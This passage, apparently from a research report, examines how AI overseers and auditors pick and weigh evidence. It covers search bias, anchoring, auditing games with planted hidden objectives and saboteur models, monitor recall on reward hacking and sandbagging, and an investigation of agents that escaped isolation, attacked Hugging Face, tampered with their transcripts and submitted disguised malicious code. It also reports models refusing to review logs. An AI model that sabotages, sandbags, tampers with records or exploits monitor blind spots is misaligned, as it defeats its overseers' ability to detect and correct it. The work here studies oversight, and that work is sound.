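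Every model gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5. It was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 9.6-point increase for Claude Fable 5 is unreliable because so many of its responses were empty that the true effect could be in either direction. The researchers also gave each model all five relevant documents in full, without any searching. In that test, document order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models, but it raised Qwen3-Next's rate of wrong answers by 7.5 points.

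The experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing the evidence, because the two set-ups also differ in several other ways. The searching agents had only three tool calls, and an agent that searched once and opened two documents had seen one document for each name, which is a tie. The models that received everything could see that Ashdown led by three documents to two. They also read full texts instead of extracts, did not have to ration tool calls, and received the documents after the first in a random order. The experiment does show that order matters a great deal when an agent has little evidence and limited means of getting more.

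Many agents sensibly declined to pick a name when faced with the tie. GLM-5 did so in 89% of its searching trials and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 64%, so the order of the evidence had fewer chances to cause a wrong answer. These refusals also complicate the comparison with the set-up that supplied all the evidence, where GLM-5 almost never gave the wrong name but declined to choose in about two thirds of trials.

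Opus 5 erred when it read too little, while MiniMax M2.5 often erred even after reading a document that supported the right answer. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened a supporting document in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in 43% of the others. MiniMax opened a supporting document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. Because the models chose which documents to open, these comparisons describe the errors but don't prove what caused them.

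### Starting with a wrong hypothesis

In another set of worlds, with three documents on each side and a budget of eight tool calls, the user added a guess to the question: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The guess was wrong. Contemporary first-hand records named someone else, and only later records named Corvane.

The wrong guess reduced accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results, and the table shows those six. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. In the table, "counter-evidence" means documents that support the correct answer. The last column shows the results when Xiao and Yu told the agent to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis.

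| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong guess | Trials in which it opened counter-evidence, without and with the guess | Wrong answers after opening it, without and with the guess | Accuracy change from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% | +30.0 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% | +40.0 points |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% | +23.0 points |
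| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% | −10.5 points |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% | +30.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% | not tested |

The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its searches, compared with 14% when there was no guess, so the keyword tool returned documents that mentioned it. A search engine that matched meanings might have done less harm, but an overseer that searches logs for a suspicious term uses a similar tool. Qwen3-Next usually had counter-evidence in its search results but did not open it. The last three models opened counter-evidence nearly as often as they did without a guess, but were more likely to reject it.

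This helps explain why telling agents to seek counter-evidence gave such uneven results. Xiao and Yu tried the instruction on six models, including Sonnet 4.6, which had no lost accuracy to recover and barely changed. Four of the six became more accurate. Three of these, Luna, Sol and Qwen3-Next, had been missing the counter-evidence, and the instruction got them to open it more often. MiniMax also opened it more often, by 7 points, but became less accurate, presumably because its errors came from how it weighed the documents. GLM-5 doesn't fit this pattern. Like MiniMax, it had been rejecting counter-evidence, yet its accuracy rose by 30 points with almost no change in what it opened, so the instruction must have affected how it judged. A milder instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate answer, raised accuracy by 11 to 21 points for Luna, Sol and GLM-5, barely changed it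 for Qwen3-Next and lowered it by 12.5 points for MiniMax. Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory, and a developer could not safely assume from them that an overseer told to seek counter-evidence will judge better.

The guess came from a user, so deference may explain part of the damage. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effect on accuracy ranged from a 6-point loss to a 9.5-point gain, and only GLM-5's gain was large enough to detect. This matters because overseers that direct their own searches usually form their own hypotheses. Anthropic saw its investigator agent fixate on early hypotheses, but a hypothesis formed from evidence midway through an investigation differs from one stated before seeing any evidence. The clearest risk in these results comes from developers telling an overseer what they expect it to find.

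### Work already done

A history of failed searches can also keep an agent on the wrong path. Xiao and Yu gave agents a transcript of ten earlier search steps that pursued a dead end, then asked them to continue. They compared this with a transcript of the same length and format that contained only irrelevant searches. They measured whether the agent ever switched to a more productive line of search.

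Qwen3-Next always switched when it had no history, 87% of the time after the irrelevant history, and 23.5% of the time after the dead end. Most of the drop therefore came from what the earlier searches were about rather than the length of the context. Seven other models also switched less after a dead end, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax was unaffected.

Xiao and Yu also told some agents that the earlier work was their own and told others that a previous assistant had done it. They detected no difference in switching between the two groups. A developer who hands a stalled investigation and all its notes to a new overseer may therefore gain little from the change.

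A record of failures can still be useful. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, gave agents five open-ended research tasks, each with an existing solution to improve. Some agents received an ordinary write-up of that solution, and others also received a structured record of what earlier agents had tried and abandoned. Agents with the record made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks, but finished ahead on only three and behind on the other two. One of those two tasks was to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip. The agent without the record thought of compressing the input to 8-bit numbers, an idea that wasn't in the record, while the agent with the record stuck to the design recommended there. When the researchers repeated both tasks with an older model, the agent with the record did better on each, so a record may constrain agents more when they are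 capable of finding something new.

### Confidence and changes of mind

An agent's confidence may depend on how it gathered its evidence as well as on what it found. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how confident three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, were in their wrong answers: one without a tool, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained to use a tool through reinforcement learning. To keep the comparison fair, they looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong.

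Average confidence in these wrong answers was higher with practised web search than without a tool, rising from 88% to 95% on one set of factual questions and from 86% to 97% on another. On three sets of mathematics problems, average confidence fell from about 97% without a tool to between 87% and 89% with practised code execution.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. The agent may then become more confident simply because it has searched. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and the agent used the tools on different subjects, with search for factual questions and code for math problems. The model was also tiny by current standards, and the researchers say they don't know how the effect changes with scale. The study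 gives a reason to measure the confidence of overseers that spend their time searching and reading, but it can't provide a correction factor for a frontier model.

Training on calibration helped, but the reward had to be designed carefully. One reward gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracted the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result. Any answer given with zero confidence therefore scored 0, whether it was correct or wrong. The small model could avoid a penalty by giving poor answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy on one question set fell from 43% under ordinary training to 22%. A revised reward, which scored every correct answer above every wrong one, kept accuracy at 45.5% and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 53 to 30 points.

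Seeing an earlier verdict affects confidence too. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked the model Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then asked again, sometimes showing the model its first answer and sometimes replacing it with "xx". The second prompt could also include advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy. Inventing the adviser let the researchers control what it recommended.

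Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and the adviser offered no opinion. Seeing the answer gave the model no new information about the city, yet its confidence rose well above what a Bayesian calculation would justify. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*, and they also found it in GPT-4o and o1-preview. When they replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one in an easier task, the model corrected it about three quarters of the time, so simple copying does not explain the bias.

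Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the odds that the model is right fall from 4 to 1 to 4 × (0.3 / 0.7), or about 1.7 to 1. The model should therefore keep its answer, with 63% confidence. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.6 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, and about 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. A shift 2.6 times too large would take the model in the example down to 37% and make it switch. Opposing advice changed Gemma's answer 85% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time when it was visible.

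These experiments tested older models on questions with two options, so newer overseers may behave differently. But the results suggest that a developer who wants a second opinion from the same model should hide the first verdict from it. They also show why having a critic challenge the overseer is a doubtful substitute, since the overseer may give way even to a weak objection.

### Judgements that do not change what the agent does

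An agent can judge its evidence correctly and still fail to act on that judgment. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents factual questions and a search tool that sometimes stopped returning relevant text. At each step, the researchers could ask the model whether the latest result was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question did not influence the search. When the tool had failed, the models they asked called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time.

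Five of the seven agents usually kept searching after five results in a row that they judged useless, stopping to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one of them. When the researchers made it answer all 284, it got 114 right.

It is reasonable to keep searching after one useless result, because a reworded query may work, and the original instructions did not mention any limit on searches. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried telling the agents more. When told they had eight actions, smaller models tended to answer on the eighth. With sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth and did no better. Writing a stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and showing the agents a running count of useless results did not lead them to stop. Enforcing the rule through the surrounding program did work. After five useless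 results in a row, the program removed every option except answering. Across a mixture of working and failing tools, this raised Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without prompting, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

Wasted searches use up budget that an overseer could have spent on other parts of the record. The overseer may also keep pursuing a lead even when its log repeatedly describes that lead as irrelevant.

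An overseer's final score can similarly fail to reflect its findings. Liu and colleagues describe an AI research reviewer that scores a submission from 1 to 5 on six dimensions and lists its flaws, labelled from "suggestion" to "critical". The overall grade depends on the average score and on meeting a minimum score in each dimension, so a critical flaw lowers the grade only if the reviewer also lowers a score. Developers who use an overseer's ratings to decide which models to release could have the same problem, and would need to check the ratings against the findings.

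### A test with three judges

None of these experiments had a second judge read exactly what the first one chose. That comparison would separate two explanations for a bad verdict. The overseer may have picked misleading evidence, or it may have judged the evidence badly because it had done the searching. A test with three judges can measure both effects:

1. A self-directed overseer searches the record of a target, opens what it likes within a fixed budget and gives a verdict with a confidence level.
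2. A fresh copy of the same model reads the same material in the same order, without the first overseer's reasoning or verdict, and answers the same question.
3. Another fresh copy reads a random sample of the record of the same length and answers the question too.

The experimenter repeats this on many targets whose guilt or innocence is known. Any difference in results between the self-directed overseer and the judge that read the same material comes from having done the search, while any difference between that judge and the one with the random sample comes from the material. Here are invented results for 200 clean targets and 200 that cheat occasionally.

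| Judge | Who chose the evidence | Clean targets flagged | Cheating targets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed overseer | The overseer itself | 50 | 160 |
| Same-evidence judge | The self-directed overseer | 30 | 150 |
| Random-sample judge | Chance | 10 | 60 |

In this example, the judge raises 20 extra false alarms because it did the search itself and another 20 because of the material it chose. If a fresh judge gave the verdict instead, it would avoid the first 20 but miss ten more cheating targets. It would still raise the other 20, because it reads the same one-sided selection. The random sample produces the fewest false alarms but misses 140 of the 200 cheating targets.

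Without clean targets, the experimenter could not tell whether a self-directed overseer that raises more alarms is better at finding misconduct or merely quicker to allege it. Agents can report significant results even in data that contain no real effects. Suppose the self-directed overseer raises an alarm and the same-evidence judge does not on 14% of clean targets, and the reverse happens on 4%, which is consistent with the table. An experiment would then need about 140 clean targets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Xiao and Yu used 200 worlds for most of their comparisons, so this is a realistic size if the records are short. Long records would take more reading, but the two extra judges only read, so together they should add no more than about twice the first overseer's reading.

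The most delicate decision is what to show the same-evidence judge. It should see everything the self-directed overseer saw, including pages of search results and leads that the overseer dropped, because some of these may count in the target's favour. If the judge received only the documents the overseer had opened, a difference between their judgements could come from missing information. The experimenter could then add the overseer's notes, and then its verdict, to find out which of them changes the result. Kumaran and colleagues' work suggests that a visible verdict could have a large effect. Xiao and Yu's comparison of dead ends suggests that the content of the notes matters more than whether the judge thinks it wrote them.

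It also matters whether the same-evidence judge knows how the overseer chose the material. In the earlier example of a transcript with 100 excerpts, one suspicious excerpt implied a 36% chance of guilt if it came up at random and 15% if a full search had produced it. A judge that doesn't know about the search has no reason to prefer the lower figure. Running the test with and without giving the judge the search terms and the number of items searched would measure how well a model can correct for selection when it has the necessary facts.

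The experiments so far suggest that whether a fresh judge would help depends on the model and the task. In Xiao and Yu's trials where the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol never gave that answer once it had opened counter-evidence. Most of its errors there came from the material it had gathered, so a fresh judge reading the same documents would probably make them too. MiniMax M2.5 rejected counter-evidence about twice as often when the user had suggested a wrong answer, so a fresh judge that never saw the suggestion might do better. When the wrong document came first in the search results, however, Sol opened a document supporting the right answer in 193 of 200 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

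The test has to change when an overseer creates its evidence by questioning the target, because there is no finished record to sample at random. The third judge could instead read the target's answers to a list of questions fixed in advance, or a random selection of the target's ordinary conversations. Petri already has something close to the same-evidence judge, because a separate model scores the conversations that the auditor steered. A developer could add the missing comparisons by asking the auditor for its own scores and by having the judge also score conversations that no auditor steered.

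## Tests of AI auditors where the answer is known

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and then test whether an auditor can find it. Because they know the answer, they can mark the auditor right or wrong, which is rarely possible with an ordinary model. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers taught a model about errors in reward models, the automated graders used in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.

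People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. There are also too few expert auditors for meaningful statistics. With an AI auditor, researchers can start many copies from the same point and count how many succeed.

### Anthropic's 2025 agents

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to its investigator agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The agent fixated on early hypotheses, so Anthropic pooled the findings of many parallel copies, which raised the success rate to 42%.

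Pooling helps because a bad first hypothesis is partly bad luck, and different copies may start with different hypotheses. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. But copies of the same model with the same tools are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so extra runs add less than this. Pooling can't reveal a behaviour that no copy tests. It also collects wrong findings along with right ones, so somebody still has to tell them apart.

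Of Anthropic's other two agents, one wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with a target to look for anything concerning. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but did so by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but the results suggest that confirming a suspicion is easier than working out what to suspect.

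These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They may also have overstated the investigator's ability at the time, because Anthropic developed and tested it on the same game.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made their 56 target models by combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger, such as a user who works at Anthropic. They ran their investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, so the overall success rate for each set comes from 896 runs.

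With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, in which a second model wrote up to 100 varied texts at a time for the target to continue. When the investigator had to write these texts itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool. The investigator did better when it didn't have to devise every test itself, but the second model supplied both more text and more variety, so it isn't clear which helped.

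Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of target to 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know which type it most resembles.

Adding the 50 highest-scoring Petri transcripts to ordinary chat slightly reduced the investigator's overall success rate, from 35.5% to 30.9%, but the effect varied greatly between behaviours. The number of successful runs out of 64 rose from 17 to 41 for targets that defer to users who are wrong, and fell from 60 to 37 for targets that withhold information to protect animals.

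When the investigator read the Petri summaries, it could chat with the target just as freely as in runs with chat alone, but it asked only about a third as many questions. In half of the runs with summaries, it used its questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised in the chat-only runs. The summaries seem to have replaced the investigator's own search instead of adding to it.

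Sheshadri and colleagues point out that part of the loss came from a poor match between Petri's sabotage scenarios and the planted behaviours. Better-matched transcripts might have helped overall, but a developer who gives an overseer worrying examples usually can't know whether the examples cover the real problem.

The investigator also misread good evidence. Some targets grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy. Another tool changed targets' internal activity to make them more honest, but these targets often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on the false leads. Its success rate fell to 22.3%.

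### What ten guesses do to the success rate

An AuditBench run counts as a success if any of up to ten guesses captures the planted behaviour, however many of the others are wrong. The investigator is told that a planted behaviour exists, encouraged to submit close to ten guesses if the evidence supports that many, and asked to keep the less certain ones. If every run submitted ten guesses and each successful run had one correct guess, a success rate of 35.5% would mean that about 3.6% of guesses were right.

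This is a reasonable way to compare tools, because the investigator gets ten guesses with each. It also suits a developer who wants leads and can check ten of them. But it is little help in deciding whether to believe any single accusation.

The number of guesses matters even more when runs are pooled. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator with plain chat identified this in 1 of 16 runs. Pooling those runs would produce up to 160 guesses, and somebody would have to recognise the correct one.

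Some guesses may also be correct without good evidence. The grader rejects vague answers, but an investigator that always included flattery among its ten guesses would be right about the flattering targets. All 56 AuditBench targets have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. Running the investigator on unmodified models would measure this.

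Even in these tests, researchers may not know everything about their targets. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours they had not planted, they found that in about a fifth of them the target finished its own answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. A bug in the training data had caused this, so the researchers retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. An investigator that reported this real defect would have received no credit, because it wasn't the planted behaviour.

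*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports both the right and wrong findings of an AI auditor that looks for defects in benchmark tasks, such as a test that rejects correct solutions. The maintainers of the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 had independently proposed fixes for 21 defects, and the auditor found 14 of them, a recall of 67%. It reported 24 findings, so 58% of them matched the maintainers' list. The true share of correct findings is probably higher, because the list was incomplete. When the researchers checked 11 of the auditor's findings on other tasks by hand, 8 were correct.

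### A blind audit of five models

Treutlein and colleagues ran a test closer to the decision a developer faces before releasing a model. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. Anthropic's internal version of Petri then examined all five with the same settings as a real pre-release audit, which produces about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does this job in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage work.

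Working alone, the automated auditor exposed one saboteur, in both its written report and its average scores. The human auditor read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% probability of being one, and each benign model less than 50%.

For the other two saboteurs, the automated auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its summaries and scores of individual transcripts. But when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report, it left out the clearest examples, and the average scores hardly reflected them. If, for example, 20 of 2,100 transcripts contain sabotage and each scores 9 instead of 3, the average rises by 20 × 6 / 2,100, or less than 0.06 points. All five models, including the benign ones, also misbehaved erratically in ways unrelated to deliberate sabotage, which would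 hide a difference that small.

Looking at the highest scores avoids this dilution, but the top transcript of thousands will look bad even for a harmless model. The human auditor therefore read the transcripts and looked for further examples. He found several clear cases for each saboteur. One benign model had given a plainly false report while monitoring another system, but he could not find a second clear case, and he kept his estimate for that model below 50%.

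The choice of scenarios can change an average score a lot, which is why Treutlein and colleagues call absolute scores meaningless. Suppose a model averages 6 for misbehaviour in hostile scenarios and 2 in ordinary ones. The same model would average 5 overall if three quarters of the scenarios were hostile, but 3 if only one quarter were. Even when models are compared on the same scenarios, the result depends on which benign model is used as the baseline. The current production model scored much lower than all five models in the game, so against that baseline even the two benign ones would have looked suspicious.

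Random guessing would label all five models correctly only one time in 32, so the auditor's success was probably not luck. But the result is limited because these saboteurs did not try to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that only underperform subtly to be much harder to catch, because each poor piece of work could pass for an honest mistake. An auditor would then have to compare performance across many tasks, which the researchers had not seen their automated auditors do well.

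### Auditors that receive the logs

An auditor can also have the right transcript and misjudge it. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson tested how well AI auditors judge transcripts by giving them ones that people had already labelled. These came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had collected 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. People had reviewed 2,690 of them, labelling 1,014 as benign and 1,676 as containing a behaviour of interest.

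Two of these behaviours are *reward hacking* (exploiting a task to get a good score without doing it properly) and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing worse than one can). The strongest auditors in Hall and Thompson's rerun caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging at a false-positive rate of 5%. In METR's original test a year earlier, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs at the same false-positive rate. Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both models refused to review the logs when given METR's original prompt.

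These auditors did not choose their evidence, so the results show how well a model can judge a transcript without the effects of a search. METR's earlier search may still have influenced the results. METR found its examples of reward hacking through unusual scores, keywords such as "cheating" and "hack", and automated classification, and then had people check them. Cheating that produced no unusual score or keyword was less likely to enter the dataset, and it might also be harder for an auditor to catch. "Nearly all" therefore applies only to the kinds of cheating that METR's searches could find.

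The sandbagging cases are less natural. METR looked for sandbagging in ordinary runs and found none apart from some agents that gave up early, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform and used another model to remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. METR warns that these examples are often obvious and that agents could sandbag more subtly. Its monitors needed to read the agent's reasoning to detect sandbagging well, whereas reading it made little difference to detecting reward hacking.

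Human labels can contain errors too. When Mohl and colleagues tested their transcript scanners on new material, the human reviewers could see the scanners' output. This helped them notice flaws they might have missed, but it may also have biased their labels towards the scanners' verdicts, which would make the scanners look more accurate than they were.

### A 5% false-positive rate in 100,000 transcripts

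Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts and agents sandbagged in 1% of them. An auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would give these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,750 | 94,250 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 flags are correct, or 14%. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person about 960 hours, or 24 weeks of full-time work. An auditor that caught all 1,000 cases would barely improve that share, because it would still raise 4,950 false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

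Although a flag alone is weak evidence against an agent, the auditor is still useful. It reduces the number of transcripts to read from 100,000 to 5,750, and a transcript it doesn't flag has only about a 0.2% chance of containing sandbagging.

The same error rates look much better on a test set that consists mostly of bad transcripts. In a sample like METR's reviewed set, where 62% of transcripts had a behaviour of interest, 96% of the flags would be correct. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) used an AI detector to find answers that agents had copied from a source instead of working out. In a hand-labelled sample with 38 copied answers and 12 honest ones, it flagged 29 of the copied answers and 2 of the honest ones, so 94% of its flags were correct. The false-positive rate was 2 in 12, or 17%. If only 1% of answers were copied, about 4% of its flags would be correct. Twelve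 honest answers are too few to measure the false-positive rate accurately, but the example shows that the 94% can't be assumed to hold where copied answers are less common.

Hall and Thompson consider estimating prevalence one of the best uses for AI auditors, but this is also harder when the behaviour is rare. In the table, the auditor flags 5.75% of transcripts, and correcting for the known error rates gives the true prevalence of 1%. But a false-positive rate of 5% measured on METR's 1,014 benign transcripts has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the real rate were 6%, the auditor would flag 6.7% of transcripts, and a developer who assumed 5% would estimate the prevalence at 2.3%. If the real rate were 4%, the estimate would be below zero. AI auditors can therefore estimate prevalence well when the behaviour is common or false positives are very rare, but a false-positive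 rate of 5% is too high for a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts.

### How much confidence to place in a verdict

AI auditors are getting much better at finding problems when somebody gives them the material. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested models on research papers with known errors. In July 2026, a model found 99% of the errors for the first time, up from about 30% for the best models eighteen months earlier. AuditBench's investigator, a small model from 2025, probably performs worse than a current frontier model would.

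Finding more problems doesn't make an auditor's confidence reliable. In AuditBench, the investigator is asked to record its confidence in each candidate, but the success rate doesn't take this into account. The July 2025 agents' success rate also measures only whether they found the hidden objective. In the saboteur game, the probabilities came from a person, and three correct verdicts are far too few to verify a confidence of 97%. An auditor who was right only 70% of the time would get three in a row right about a third of the time.

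*Research sabotage in ML codebases* comes closer to testing calibration. Its AI auditors received a research paper and its code, with a 50% chance that somebody had sabotaged the code, and estimated the probability of sabotage. The researchers scored these estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged case receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen honest one. An auditor that gave every sabotaged case 98% and every honest case 97% would get a perfect score, despite being almost certain that every honest case was sabotaged. Comparing the estimates with how often sabotage had occurred could show whether the auditors were calibrated.

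Agreement between auditors does not replace testing them on cases where the answer is known. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI auditors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reviewed the same 40 agent runs, and none of the 120 verdicts reported cheating. This suggests that no auditor was unusually lenient towards models from its own company, but all three could have missed the same thing. The auditors also reviewed five runs with known cheating and reliably detected the obvious cases. Five runs are too few to measure recall, since an auditor that catches only 55% of cheating would still have about a 5% chance of catching all five.

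Calibration also depends on how common guilt is among the targets. Suppose half the targets in a test are guilty, and an auditor's guilty verdicts at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The evidence behind such a verdict multiplies the odds of guilt by 9, from 1:1 to 9:1. If only 5% of real targets are guilty, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of 32%. An auditor whose instructions reveal that every target is guilty, as in AuditBench, has no reason to adjust its confidence for how common guilt is.

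To test whether a self-directed overseer's confidence matches its accuracy, researchers would have to let it search both guilty and clean targets and record the probability that each is guilty before revealing the answer. They would need about 85 independent verdicts given with 90% confidence to tell whether the overseer is right 90% of the time or only 80%. AuditBench supplies 56 guilty targets, but the test would also need clean ones and enough verdicts given with close to 90% confidence.

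## An AI-assisted investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Investigators of a real incident have no answer key to check an AI overseer against. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Some agents also altered parts of their own transcripts.

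OpenAI let three researchers examine the incident: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and published their findings on 26 August. Their main sources were the agents' transcripts and a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels. AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These *analysis agents* used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided free, and wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

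### Layers of selection

Several rounds of selection lay between the full record and the published findings:

1. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the researchers.
2. OpenAI searched for the relevant transcripts. It found a first set of about 285 by looking for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. It found a later set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first, through a simple text match for the location of the message board.
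3. Sol read all the transcripts in chunks, once for each of twelve topics, such as attempts to deceive humans. For each chunk, it listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
4. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, followed up some of them in the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions with the most noteworthy examples. Analysis agents often managed several layers of sub-agents.
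5. The researchers read part of this output and some of the passages it pointed to. For three of the twelve topics, they had no time to read much of the final analysis.
6. OpenAI reviewed the text before publication. It could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

The third step covered every transcript, as the scanners that Mohl and colleagues built did. It returned a shortlist of interesting entries. But the analysis agents became self-directed overseers in the fourth step, when they chose which of those entries to pursue.

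### What the first set of transcripts left out

On their second visit, the researchers tested whether the first set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an analysis agent look for the transcript each message came from. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and only three of those came from agents in the first set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

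The search for signs of intrusion had therefore missed most of it. The researchers needed the message board to see how much was missing, because reading the 285 transcripts more closely could not have shown them. OpenAI had copied the board independently of the search, but the researchers received the full copy only late on the last day of their first visit.

After this test, OpenAI supplied the larger set, and the researchers' account of the incident changed a great deal. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote afterwards that until the third visit they had not known about the altered transcripts, the agent that had coordinated much of the work, or the broad structure of the agents' projects. Cotra explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra* that before then they could not tell whether the agents' talk of "holds" and "vetoes" served a purpose or was a kind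 of play-acting. The larger set may not fully explain the change, because by the third visit the researchers could also run Sol ten times as fast as on the first.

### Errors by the analysis agents

Wijk and colleagues describe several errors that they did not notice for some time. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent that searched the transcripts for anything interesting made many claims that did not hold up, but also found some real conflicts between the attackers.

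Sol also missed things in transcripts it had read. An early sweep for deception failed to catch the altered transcripts. After finding examples in follow-up work, the researchers ran a sweep specifically for tampering, which found 96 cases. It still missed some, including tampering by the agent that had started the message board, so the published figure of roughly 7% of transcripts is probably too low. Sol also produced false positives. In a sweep for agents that considered alerting humans, only three to six of the ten hits were real.

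The wording of a question could change the answer considerably. When Sol looked for agents with a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, it found them in at least 20% of the dataset. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of cheating the scoring program.

The most troubling error concerned an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the researchers to review the write-up, suggested that it might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board, and might have believed that the code's owner had approved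 too. Albergotti likens this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had agreed to the job.

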